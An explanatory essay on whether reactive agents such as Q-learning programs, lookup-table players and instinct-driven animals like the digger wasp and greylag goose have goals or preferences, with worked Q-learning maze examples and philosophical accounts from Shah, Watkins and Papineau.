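# Do Q-learning agents and instinct-driven agents have preferences or goals?

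## What separates knowing what to do from wanting something?

Reactive agents are animals or programs that respond to the present situation by a rule, without predicting what their responses will bring about. Animals acting on instinct or habit are familiar examples. The best-studied examples in computer science are Q-learning programs, which learn from experience a score for each action in each situation and then mostly take the action with the highest score. Reactive agents can be very good at what they do, but philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether they have preferences or goals, or whether following a rule that reliably brings about a result amounts to wanting that result.

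The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, illustrated the difficulty with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The first takes the board and the rules of the game and finds its move by minimax, a search procedure that works backwards from finished games. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each earlier position gets the best score among the positions reachable from it if the program is to move, and the worst if the opponent is. The program plays the move that leads to the highest score. The second program has a table that lists one move for each board, with no rules or scores, and it plays the move listed for the current board.

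The tic-tac-toe table would need at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, since each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, and many of those boards can never occur in play. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) puts the size of such a table for chess at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Someone could make the tic-tac-toe table by running minimax once on every board and writing down the results. The two programs would then play every game identically, but most people would be inclined to describe only the searching program as aiming to win.

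Shah distinguishes the two by what happens when the game changes. Suppose that three in a row now loses, and X has two marks in the top row with the third square free. If completing the row used to be the winning move, the table still lists it, so the program that uses the table plays it and loses. The minimax program uses the new rules, so it gives that move a score of −1 and plays elsewhere if it can. Shah's rough criterion is that an agent pursues a goal if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

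The criterion depends on the minimax program receiving the new rules. A version with the old rules built in would complete the row, just as the table player does. In the comments on Adam Shimi's *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), Shimi asked Shah about this kind of agent, which predicts outcomes but does not update its predictions when the environment changes, and Shah agreed that this makes it less goal-directed. That answer is open to doubt, because a person who had not heard about the new rule would also complete the row, and nobody would infer that she did not care about winning. The reversed game tests both whether an agent chooses by outcomes and whether it has correct information about them.

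### Four agents and one game

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The definition is deliberately undemanding, and they apply it even to a clock. They describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Calling something an agent in this sense therefore doesn't imply that it wants anything.

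A state is the situation the agent faces, here the board with the marks on it, and an action is something the agent can do there, here a move. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state; textbooks usually write it π, so π(s) is the action for state s. Shah's two programs have the same policy under the original rules but produce its moves differently. Reward is the number a learning agent receives after each action and learns from, for instance 1 for a winning move, −1 when the game is lost and 0 otherwise. Reward differs from the scores in minimax because it arrives after the agent has acted, while the minimax program computes its scores for positions it has not reached.

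Shah's example of a minimax player and a table player leaves open where the table came from. Shimi noticed this when he compared the players with model-based learning programs, which build a representation of what actions lead to, and model-free ones, which don't. He argued that the minimax player resembles a model-based program, but that the table player resembles a model-free one only if experience of the game has shaped the table's entries. A table that a programmer typed in by hand is a different case. The comparison therefore needs to separate inborn rules from learned ones. It also needs to separate rules that list only an action from rules that attach a value to every action. With the planner, this gives four agents.

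| Agent | What it holds | Source of its contents | How it picks a move | When three in a row begins to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn policy table | One move for each board | Natural selection, or a programmer in its place | Looks up the move | It completes the row for as long as it lives; only its descendants can differ |
| Learned policy table | One move for each board | The agent's own past games | Looks up the move | It completes the row until further training changes the entry |
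| Q-table | A number for each possible move on each board | The agent's own past games | Takes the move with the highest number | It completes the row until repeated defeats push that number below another |
| Planner | A model of the game and a way to score outcomes | Either source | Predicts where each move leads and takes the best | It avoids the row as soon as its model includes the new rule |

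Each number in a Q-table, called an action value, estimates the total reward from making a given move and playing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning adjusts these numbers after each move. It does not require the agent to represent which board will come next or why a move has a high number. The agent may therefore "know" that the top right corner is worth 0.9 without representing the completed row that gives it that value.

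Some animal behaviour comes close to the inborn policy table, though real animals do not fit these categories neatly. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. They offer this as an illustration and give no experimental details, so it is weak evidence about beetles. But it shows how movements suited to closing a nest can continue when they can no longer close it.

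A learned policy table can be made from a trained Q-table by copying out the highest-scoring move for each board and deleting the scores. An agent using the policy table then plays the same way as one using the Q-table, provided the Q-table agent has stopped learning and no longer tries moves at random. Anyone who thinks that only the agent with the Q-table wants to win has to explain why wanting to win depends on keeping the scores.

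### Goals and preferences

In ordinary use, a goal is an outcome an agent acts to bring about, and a preference is a ranking of options that guides its choices. Neither definition is settled, but both are good enough to start with.

*Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, defines a goal as a proposition that the agent wants to be true. An achievement goal concerns a final state, such as Sam having his coffee. A maintenance goal, such as not making a mess, has to hold in every state along the way. When outcomes compete, the agent needs richer preferences. An ordinal preference only ranks outcomes, as when Sam likes cappuccino better than black coffee and black coffee better than tea. A cardinal preference also has magnitudes, which can represent how much extra mess Sam would put up with for a better cup. These definitions are useful to somebody designing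 a robot, but they don't help much with the table player, because the definition of a goal already contains the word "wants".

Poole and Mackworth hold that the only reason to choose one action over another is that it leads to more desirable outcomes, so rankings of actions are secondary to rankings of outcomes. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the word "preference" more loosely, for learned numbers that make an agent more likely to pick one action than another, whatever the action leads to. A Q-table ranks actions, but people disagree about whether it also ranks outcomes and whether it must do so for the agent to have preferences.

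People disagree about how much an agent must do or represent before an outcome counts as its goal. Psychologists who study animal learning require that the agent's behaviour be controlled by knowledge of what an action leads to and what that result is worth. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This description doesn't mention knowledge, and it is unclear whether the tic-tac-toe table player meets it. The player does what makes winning more likely as long as the rules stay the same, but it fails if "whatever" also covers games with new rules.

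Shah describes a case where his standard and the psychologists' differ. A robot gets out of mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. If a maze's walls all connect, this always leads to the exit, even if the robot has never been in that maze. One can predict where the robot will end up by assuming that it is trying to get out, but it has only a rule about hands and walls, with no map or representation of an exit. Replying to Shimi, Shah said that even a hard-coded version of this robot seemed somewhat goal-directed to him, and that he sees goal-directedness as a spectrum. Shimi thought it mattered whether the robot had learned the rule, because he would assume that a robot that had learned it had inferred it from a model of mazes.

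If having a goal requires this little, it is hard to deny that any system has one. One could say that the table player's goal is to make the moves in its table, and it would pursue that goal perfectly under any rules. Shah considers this and sets it aside as a "weird complicated goal". He wants to count human well-being as a goal, but not following one particular policy or picking actions that begin with the letter A. He concedes that he does not know how to draw this line in theory. Requiring a system to search for the best action by some standard would not draw it either, since a program could search its options for ones that begin with A.

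Another problem is how finely to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. It might want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a single run fits all three. Swapping the cheese or moving it to another maze can distinguish some of these goals, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that one can always add another condition to the description, and that no general method determines where to stop.

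### Three places to look for a goal

Someone who insists that the tic-tac-toe table player has the goal of winning could support that claim in very different ways, depending on where she thinks goals are found.

She could open the program and look at its present mechanism. The minimax player has one part that checks for three in a row and another that scores the result, and changing either one changes the play in a predictable way. The table player contains only boards and moves, with no comparable parts. Trained neural networks are much harder to inspect because nobody has labelled their parts. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with direct probes for goal-relevant representations inside agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. With this method, researchers can judge an agent's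 behaviour against what it internally represents as true, as one would need to do to excuse the player who never heard that the rules had changed.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a system. Different mechanisms can make a mouse pursue cheese, and a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed at cheese without representing cheese. In a small test, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. That program did no better than chance. This is thin evidence about goals in agents, since the networks only sorted data points into classes and never acted on an environment, but it shows that what a system was trained to do can be hard to tell from its parts. The question about mechanism is whether an agent has a goal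 only if something inside it represents the outcome and helps select the action, or whether stored values or a bare rule are enough.

If the table player contains no goal, one might still explain why its table has these moves and not others. A reader of Shah's essay suggested that creating the table, or even just specifying it, involves goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal picks this behaviour out of the large space of possible behaviours, but added that the goal need not be internal to the system. Russell and Norvig similarly list goals for various programs, such as a healthy patient for a system that diagnoses disease. They note that these goals describe the standard by which people judge the design, and that the program need not represent them.

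An agent's history matters here. Russell and Norvig imagine a clockmaker who foresees that the owner will travel to Australia and builds the clock to adjust itself by six hours on the right day. The clock behaves well, but the intelligence seems to belong to the clockmaker, and one might think the wanting does too. Natural selection shaped the beetle, so its apparent purpose has no designer to belong to. For a Q-learning agent, a programmer typically chooses the reward, and the agent learns the numbers in its table from its own experience. In each case, one can ask whether a result that explains why a rule exists is therefore a goal of the agent that follows it. A table with the same entries produced by accident would be a hard test case, because it would perform just as well without that history.

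A goal can also be treated as part of an observer's best description of the behaviour, rather than as something found in the agent's mechanism or history. Someone who plays against the table without seeing inside it will predict its moves very well by assuming that it is trying to win, but someone with a copy of the table can look up the next move and gains nothing from the assumption. Shah points out that people often stop talking about a system's goals in this way once they understand it. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play a video game by playing against itself. Someone who knows how it trained can predict that it has never met certain tricks, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible, and will probably cope badly with them. Shah leaves open whether attributing a goal states a fact about the agent, namely that the goal accurately predicts what it will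 do in new situations, or only reflects the observer's lack of a better model.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his later work, explicitly ties goal-directedness to the observer: if it is a good idea for you to model a system as choosing whatever scores highest on some scale of value, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, such a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. But the table player's opponent and the person with the copy of the table are describing the same program, and both predict its next move correctly. Is there a further fact about what the program wants that one of them has right and the other has missed?

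## What does a Q-learning agent learn and store?

If there is a further fact about what a program wants, it should be easiest to find in a program so simple that one can write down everything it stores. Q-learning produces such programs, though its inventor, the computer scientist Chris Watkins, was thinking about animals. In his short memoir *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls trying and failing to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. At a workshop in 1987, he asked a speaker about animal learning and was told that it had "all been done", but he realised that this was not true.

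Watkins found a framework in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a family of methods for calculating the best policy in a Markov decision process. Such a process has states, actions and rewards. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened earlier. The book's methods required knowing all the probabilities and rewards in advance. He wondered what a small animal could learn, and how much it would need to remember, if it lived inside such a process without knowing its structure and experienced it one state at a time.

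Ecologists could use dynamic programming to calculate the best policy for an animal, but Watkins did not find it plausible that animals do such calculations themselves. His doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), described a way to learn the values of actions directly from experience, without modelling the environment or remembering situations or actions for more than a short time. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, pointed out that the proof Watkins had sketched did not show that the method converges with probability 1. Watkins and Dayan published a proof that does in *Q-Learning* (1992).

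### The update rule

Q(s,a) is the entry in the agent's Q-table for action a in state s. The starting numbers are arbitrary, and programmers often use zeros. The agent observes its state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The sign := means "becomes". The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry for the new state s′ among the actions a′ available there. If the new state ends the run, this term is 0. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and as 8.1 if it is two steps away.

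The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, according to the agent's table. Subtracting the old entry from this estimate gives the temporal-difference error. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error that the update adds to the old entry. With α = 0.5, the entry moves halfway to the new estimate.

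The agent therefore revises one estimate using another, so it doesn't have to remember its route. Watkins points out in his lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a Q-learning agent remembers only its previous state and action, and only for one step. It can still learn a policy that yields rewards over a much longer time than its memory covers. He suggests, with a question mark, that this might be "entry level learning" for simple organisms.

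### Cheese on the left, water on the right

Take a maze with three places. Each run starts at A, where Left leads to B and Right leads to C. At B the agent can only eat cheese, which gives a reward of 10. At C it can only drink water, which gives 4. Eating or drinking ends the run, and moving gives no reward. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let all four entries start at 0.

Suppose the agent goes left on its first run. The move brings no reward, and the entry for eating at B is still 0, so Q(A,Left) stays at 0. The agent then eats the cheese, and Q(B,eat) rises from 0 to 5, halfway to 10. On the second run, the move to B again brings no reward, but the best entry at B is now 5. The new estimate for going left is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Q(A,Left) rises halfway to it, to 2.25. Eating the cheese again raises Q(B,eat) to 7.5, so on the third run the new estimate for going left is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and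 Q(A,Left) rises from 2.25 to 4.5.

| Runs to the left | Q(A,Left) | Q(B,eat) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 8.90 | 9.99 |

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes this as credit for a reward passing back through the actions that led to it. The credit moves back one step per run. If the cheese were at the end of a corridor and took twenty actions to reach and eat, the first action would still have a value of 0 after nineteen runs.

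With enough runs in both directions, Q(B,eat) approaches 10 and Q(C,drink) approaches 4. Q(A,Left) approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Q(A,Right) approaches 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. At these values every temporal-difference error is 0, so more runs through the same maze don't change them. An agent that takes the action with the highest entry goes left at A.

### Exploration and convergence

An agent that always took the highest entry might never find this out. Suppose it breaks ties by tossing a coin. The first visit to each side leaves both entries at A at 0, so the agent tosses again. The first side it visits twice gets a positive entry, and from then on the agent always goes that way. There is a 50% chance that this is the side with water, in which case the agent drinks water for the rest of its life and Q(A,Left) stays at 0.

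A common remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. Watkins demonstrates this with an agent that has to reach a target on a large grid. The penalty is 0.001 for each step and 0.02 for a step through a puddle, and the reward for reaching the target is 1. The agent takes a random step one time in ten but still develops what he calls "path habits", because early lucky successes can influence its routes for a long time. It also explores too little if its starting numbers are too low. If they are too high, it keeps trying everything, because each action it tries then looks worse than the ones it has not tried. In *Turing Award 2025*, he concludes that reinforcement learning is in a sense only half an algorithm, and that controlling exploration is the other half.

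Watkins and Dayan proved that the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 in any finite Markov decision process, under four conditions. The agent must keep its values in a look-up table, the rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair of state and action, the learning rates must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets the agent overcome any starting error, and the finite sum of squares makes later updates small enough for random variation in outcomes to average out. A learning rate of 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on meets both requirements.

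A constant α of 0.5 fails the condition on squares. The entries for the maze settle anyway, because each action there always has the same result. *Learning from Experiences*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, has an example in which the entries would not settle. A healthy person can relax or go to a party, and partying sometimes leaves her healthy and sometimes makes her sick. With α fixed at 0.3, each party moves the entry for partying while healthy towards that party's result, so the entry ends up near the right value but never settles on it.

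The correct values are those that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Only one table satisfies the equation for a given world. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that putting two different tables into the right-hand side gives results that are closer together than the tables were, so the two tables cannot both come out unchanged. Several policies may be equally good when actions tie, but they all share the same optimal values. The table's starting values and the agent's route make no difference in the end.

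A table is impractical when the states are, say, images on a screen. In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaced the table with a neural network that took in the pixels of an Atari game and produced a value for each possible action. As Butlin describes it, the reward was the change in the game score, and the system reached human-level performance. It had to train on each game separately, and it lost its ability at one game when it trained on another. The convergence proof does not cover such systems, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a look-up table. Newer methods still train networks towards the same kind of target. The discussion below concerns the values themselves, though a network that computes them may also contain other information.

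### Two worlds with the same Q-table

The finished table for the maze contains four numbers, and nothing in it connects Q(A,Left) with B. During learning, each time the agent moved left from A, it used the best entry at B to revise Q(A,Left). But it stored only the revised number and kept no record that the entry at B had contributed to it.

We can see how much this leaves out by building a second world, where going left at A ends the run immediately with a reward of 9 and going right ends it with 3.6. B and C still exist, and the cheese and water there still give 10 and 4, but no passage leads to them, so the agent gets there only when an experimenter puts it there. Watkins and Dayan's theorem allows this, because it does not require each step of experience to begin where the last one ended.

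| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Going left at A | Gives 0 and leads to B | Gives 9 and ends the run |
| Going right at A | Gives 0 and leads to C | Gives 3.6 and ends the run |
| Eating at B | Gives 10 | Gives 10 |
| Drinking at C | Gives 4 | Gives 4 |
| Final Q(A,Left) | 9 | 9 |
| Final Q(A,Right) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Final Q(B,eat) | 10 | 10 |
| Final Q(C,drink) | 4 | 4 |

The two agents end up with identical tables, so they choose the same action in every state. Going left gets the agent to the cheese in the first world but has nothing to do with the cheese in the second. Someone who has only the table cannot tell whether going left leads to the cheese, so the table does not determine what going left is for.

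An inspector who knew that γ was 0.9 might notice that 9 is nine-tenths of 10 and 3.6 is nine-tenths of 4, and guess that Left leads to the cheese and Right to the water. That guess would be right only in the first world. She could tell the two worlds apart if she had watched the agents learn. After the first three runs to the left, Q(A,Left) is 0, 2.25 and 4.5 in the first world, and 4.5, 6.75 and 7.875 in the second. But the agents don't store these earlier values.

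### Recovering the reward

One could find out what going left is for by recovering the reward of each action from its value. Moving one term of the Bellman equation to the other side gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]

In the first world, going left leads to B, where the best entry is 10, so the reward for going left is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. In the second world, going left ends the run, so the reward is 9 − 0 = 9. Calculating either reward requires already knowing where going left leads. If going left led to B or C with equal probability, the average of their best entries would be 7 and the reward would be 9 − 0.9 × 7 = 2.7. A Q-learning agent works without these transition probabilities.

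*The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that any continuous Q-function is the optimal Q-function for the reward defined by the formula above. So for any map of the maze, we can find rewards that fit the table. Suppose the passages cross, so that Left leads to the water and Right to the cheese, and the agent receives a reward of 5.4 in the left passage and −5.4 in the right. Then going left is worth 5.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 9, and going right is worth −5.4 + 0.9 × 10 = 3.6. The table is unchanged, but the agent now goes to the water instead of the cheese.

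Even someone who knows all the transition probabilities cannot always fully recover the reward from the action values. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers rewards that depend on where an action happens to lead. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability. The reward might be 2 either way, or 4 for reaching B and 0 for reaching C. Both average 2, and only the average affects the action value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the optimal values leave the same ambiguity. In the maze, the result of every action is certain, so this problem does not arise.

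Someone who knew the rewards could use the same equation to recover the map. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) does this for worlds without chance. In the first world, Left must lead to a place whose best entry is (9 − 0) / 0.9 = 10, and only B has a best entry of 10. The method requires that no two states have the same value. If the water were as good as the cheese, one could not tell whether Left led to B or to C.

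In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) examine how often such ties matter. In an ordinary maze with one rewarded exit, the value of a place depends only on its distance from the exit, so ties are common. But they prove that in finite worlds without chance, almost any reward function avoids the problem, even for an agent trained on a single goal. When actions have chance results, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. They also tested the idea on a simulated robot arm trained with a value-based method to reach four positions. The model they extracted of the arm's movements was very accurate, even though the learned values were not.

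Letcher and colleagues suggest that we can view a model recovered in this way as the agent's subjective belief about its environment. This seems too generous for a single maze. Their procedure requires the reward function as well as the Q-values, and the agent's table doesn't contain the reward function. Without it, the Q-values fit both worlds, which differ in their rewards as well as their passages. The agent also chooses by comparing 9 with 3.6 and going left, without doing anything like this calculation.

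### What a planner stores

A planner stores its model separately from its scores for outcomes, while a Q-learning agent merges the two into one number. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* distinguishes knowing that a left turn leads to Cedar Street from knowing how desirable it is to be there. In the first world, a planner stores that Left leads to B, that Right leads to C, that eating at B gives 10 and that drinking at C gives 4. When it needs to choose, it calculates that going left is worth 9. A planner in the second world would also arrive at 9, but it would store that going left gives 9 and ends the run, so someone who inspected the two planners could tell them apart.

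As in the reversed game of tic-tac-toe, the difference affects behaviour when the world changes. Suppose someone swaps the passages in the first world, so that Left now leads to the water and Right to the cheese, and moving still gives no reward. A planner that learns of the swap changes two entries in its model and goes right on the next run. The Q-learning agent has no such entries to change, so it goes left. Over three runs, its value for going left falls from 9 to 6.3, then 4.95, then about 4.3. The value keeps falling towards 3.6, the old value for going right, but never drops below it. Without exploration, the agent therefore goes left forever. A single random step to the right raises the value of that action to 6.3, and from then on the agent goes to the cheese. If someone spoils the cheese instead, the planner can adjust just as directly. Psychologists use changes of this kind to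 detect habits.

*Models of morality* calls model-free evaluation retrospective because it relies on what an action has brought in the past. This is accurate for a plain Q-learning agent, but many agents combine model-free and model-based methods. In 1990, Sutton described Dyna, a design for agents that learn a model of the world as they act and use it to improve their values and policy. Other agents, such as DQN, store past experiences and learn from each one repeatedly. Adamczyk calls such a store the simplest model of how the world works, since one can look up what followed when the agent acted in a similar state before. Watkins and Dayan had noted that an agent that replays its old experiences infinitely often ends up with the values it would have calculated from a model based on them. They concluded that model-free and model-based learning form more of a continuum than a dichotomy. But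 these agents can still choose actions by looking up their values, and use their models and memories only to train those values.

One can also add only the information that the Q-values lack. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) set out to explain what an agent expects its actions to achieve, and they argue that this cannot in general be recovered from Q-values. Their proof uses a small world where two first moves lead along different paths to the same total reward, so the value of the starting state does not show which path the agent will take. The proof does not fully support their conclusion, because someone with the whole Q-table and a map of the world could trace the path from either first move. The two worlds described above support the conclusion better, because they do not rely on tied values and the missing information is the map itself.

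Their remedy is a "belief map", which the agent learns alongside its Q-table by a similar update. For each action, the map records how often the agent can expect to take each action from then on, with later ones counting for less. In the first world, the entry for going left would have a 1 for going left itself and 0.9 for eating the cheese. Multiplying these by their rewards, 0 and 10, and adding the results gives the action value of 9. In the second world, the entry would have only the 1 for going left, which gives 9 when multiplied by the reward of 9. The belief maps differ although the Q-tables are the same, so a reader could tell from the belief map whether going left leads to the cheese. The agent would still choose its actions using only the Q-table.

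## How does an instinct differ from a learned action value?

A Q-learning agent starts with arbitrary action values and makes many poor choices before its table becomes useful. Many animals respond suitably the first time they meet a situation because they have inherited the response. An instinct, in this sense, is a disposition, produced by natural selection rather than individual learning, to respond to a stimulus. Unlike a Q-table, it does not depend on rewards received during the animal's life, and it may not involve assigning values to anything.

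### The goose and the wasp

In a 1938 paper on the greylag goose, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the biological study of animal behaviour, described how a nesting goose retrieves an egg she sees outside her nest. She stretches out her neck, places her bill beyond the egg and draws it back towards her, making small sideways movements with her bill to stop the egg from slipping off. If the egg disappears once she has begun to pull, she keeps drawing her bill back to her breast, but the sideways movements stop. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the egg only triggers the pull, which then runs to its end by itself, while the sideways movements depend on continuing contact with the egg. The goose therefore corrects the small error of an egg drifting to one side but not the much larger error of the egg being gone.

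Writers on the mind more often cite the digger wasp *Sphex*. A female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance as food for her young. She leaves it there, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, wrote in 1963 that this once happened forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made his version famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

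Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. In 1879, Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times before giving up. But when he tried the same thing with another colony of the same species, the wasps began to drag the cricket straight in, some sooner than others. Around 1900, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American species. Their wasp went in alone four times but took her grasshopper with her the fifth time. A 1931 popular science book, probably Wooldridge's source, gave the Peckhams' result directly after Fabre's. Wooldridge left out both that result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

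The most systematic test Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen places around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in from the wrong position. Walter Teschner had noted in 1959 that some digger wasps go inside partly to turn round.

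These results refute the claim that every *Sphex* repeats herself endlessly, but they don't establish that a wasp wants a well-stocked burrow, because a response that simply weakened with repetition would also break the loop. Gerard Baerends found better evidence of flexibility in a related wasp that provisions several nests at once. She checks the larva and the remaining caterpillars in a nest, then adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. Baerends explained the mixture of rigid and flexible behaviour by internal states, each of which makes the wasp ready for one group of actions and not for others. These states function much like drives.

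### What a drive adds

The philosopher David Papineau arranges simple organisms on a ladder in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001). Each rung has a rule, in which R is a response, C is a condition the organism perceives, and D is a drive, such as hunger. The examples in the last column are only illustrations.

| Organism | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotomaton | Do R | An animal that filters sea water all day |
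| Opportunist | If C, do R | An insect that flies towards light |
| Needer | If C and D, do R | A fish that feeds only when it is hungry |
| Chooser | If C and D, do R, provided that D is the strongest drive | A hungry fish that stops feeding to flee |
| Learner | The chooser's rule, once experience has shown that R brings reward in C under D | A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever |

Evolution has no ladder of this kind. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) discusses a similar scheme of Dennett's and accepts the complaint that Darwinians should expect trees rather than scales, but he replies that some evolutionary changes can only happen after others. Papineau's rungs are ordered this way, since an organism must have drives before it can act on its strongest one. But they do not sort whole species neatly. According to *The Evolution, Development, and Modification of Behavior*,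 direct responses to particular stimuli are enough for most invertebrates that live alone, and such an animal does not need to keep a record of its past. Baerends's wasp is an exception, since she lives alone but keeps a record of each of her nests.

An opportunist always gives the same response to the same stimulus, but a needer's response also depends on its own condition. The goose is a needer in this respect, because she stretches out her neck in response to an egg outside the nest only around the time she is brooding. Her drive determines whether she retrieves the egg, but does not make her check that it has arrived.

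A Q-learning agent can have something similar if its state includes how hungry or thirsty it is. In the maze with cheese on the left and water on the right, it would need one set of four values for when it is hungry and another for when it is thirsty. It could then learn to go left when hungry and right when thirsty. But updating one set would not change the other, so an agent that had always been hungry in the maze would still have its arbitrary starting values for being thirsty there, even if it had drunk the water many times.

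### Does an instinct represent its result?

Papineau argues in *Human Minds* that even a simple organism has information about what its responses lead to as soon as it has drives. For example, a fish might snap at small moving things (B) when one is in view (C), but only if it is hungry. It inherited this disposition because its ancestors got food (O) by snapping at such things.

The biological purpose of hunger is to produce behaviour that gets food, so Papineau concludes that hunger represents food. On his theory of representation, known as teleosemantics, a state represents whatever has to be true for it to serve its biological purpose. The disposition to snap at small moving things can serve its purpose only if snapping at them gets food. So the disposition to do B in C under a drive for O represents that B in C will produce O. If an angler hangs a lure in front of the fish, the fish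 falsely represents that snapping at the lure will get it food.

Papineau argues that the fish's tendency to snap must have some physical basis in the fish, and that this basis interacts with the fish's other states as a sentence meaning "snapping brings food" would. The tendency combines with the drive for food and the perception of something small and moving to produce the snap, and he calls this process a rudimentary practical inference. His argument answers the possible objection that the fish knows how to feed without knowing that snapping brings food, because it stores only a tendency to behave and nothing like a sentence.

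This reply explains how a disposition could function as a premise, but most of its argument depends on teleosemantics. Someone could accept every fact about the fish and its ancestors and still deny that its ancestry gives its disposition a content. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object to grounding norms in what past selection favoured, and instead ground them in how an organism maintains itself now. On their approach, a fish's ancestry would not determine what its behaviour is for.

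The choice matters for the two maze agents with identical Q-tables. In one world, Left leads to the cheese, and in the other it ends the run with a reward of its own. Suppose both agents have a drive for cheese. Papineau extends his account to dispositions that an animal learns through reward, so the first agent's disposition to go left would represent that Left brings cheese. The second agent's disposition would not, because going left has never brought it cheese. This difference lies entirely in the agents' histories, so neither agent could use it.

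### The primate that cannot join two facts

Papineau describes how little an organism can do with information in this form. In his example, a primate has two inborn dispositions. When it is hungry, it shakes apple trees to bring down the fruit. When a predator threatens it and apples are within reach, it throws them. A predator then appears near an apple tree with no apples on the ground. By his account, the primate has the information that shaking produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators. It still doesn't shake the tree, because only hunger makes it shake trees, and it is frightened. A planner with the same two facts in its model would work out that it should shake the tree and throw what falls.

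Natural selection could solve this one problem for the primate's descendants. If some of its relatives happened to shake trees when threatened, they would survive more often, and the behavior could spread as a third inborn disposition. Each new combination would have to evolve separately in this way.

Instrumental conditioning, in which reward strengthens a response, also produces responses tied to a drive and a perceived condition. Papineau points out that a primate that has learned to shake trees when hungry and to throw apples when threatened is in exactly the same position as one born with those dispositions. The only difference is that experience, rather than ancestry, caused them. The primate has never been rewarded for shaking a tree while threatened, so conditioning has not taught it to do that.

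Q-learning gives the same result as Papineau's account for the primate's first encounter, but the primate could learn quickly afterwards. Let repelling a predator bring a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 as in the maze. The entry for throwing when threatened with apples at hand has already reached 10. Every entry for being threatened beside a tree without apples is still 0, so nothing favours shaking the tree, whatever the table lists for a hungry primate there. Now suppose the primate shakes the tree by chance and apples fall. It is then in a state whose best entry is 10, so the new estimate for shaking is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the entry rises from 0 to 4.5 before the primate has thrown anything. If nothing else it tries works better, it will shake the tree the next time. The primate needed only one accidental shake to connect the two steps, but it could not have connected them without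 one.

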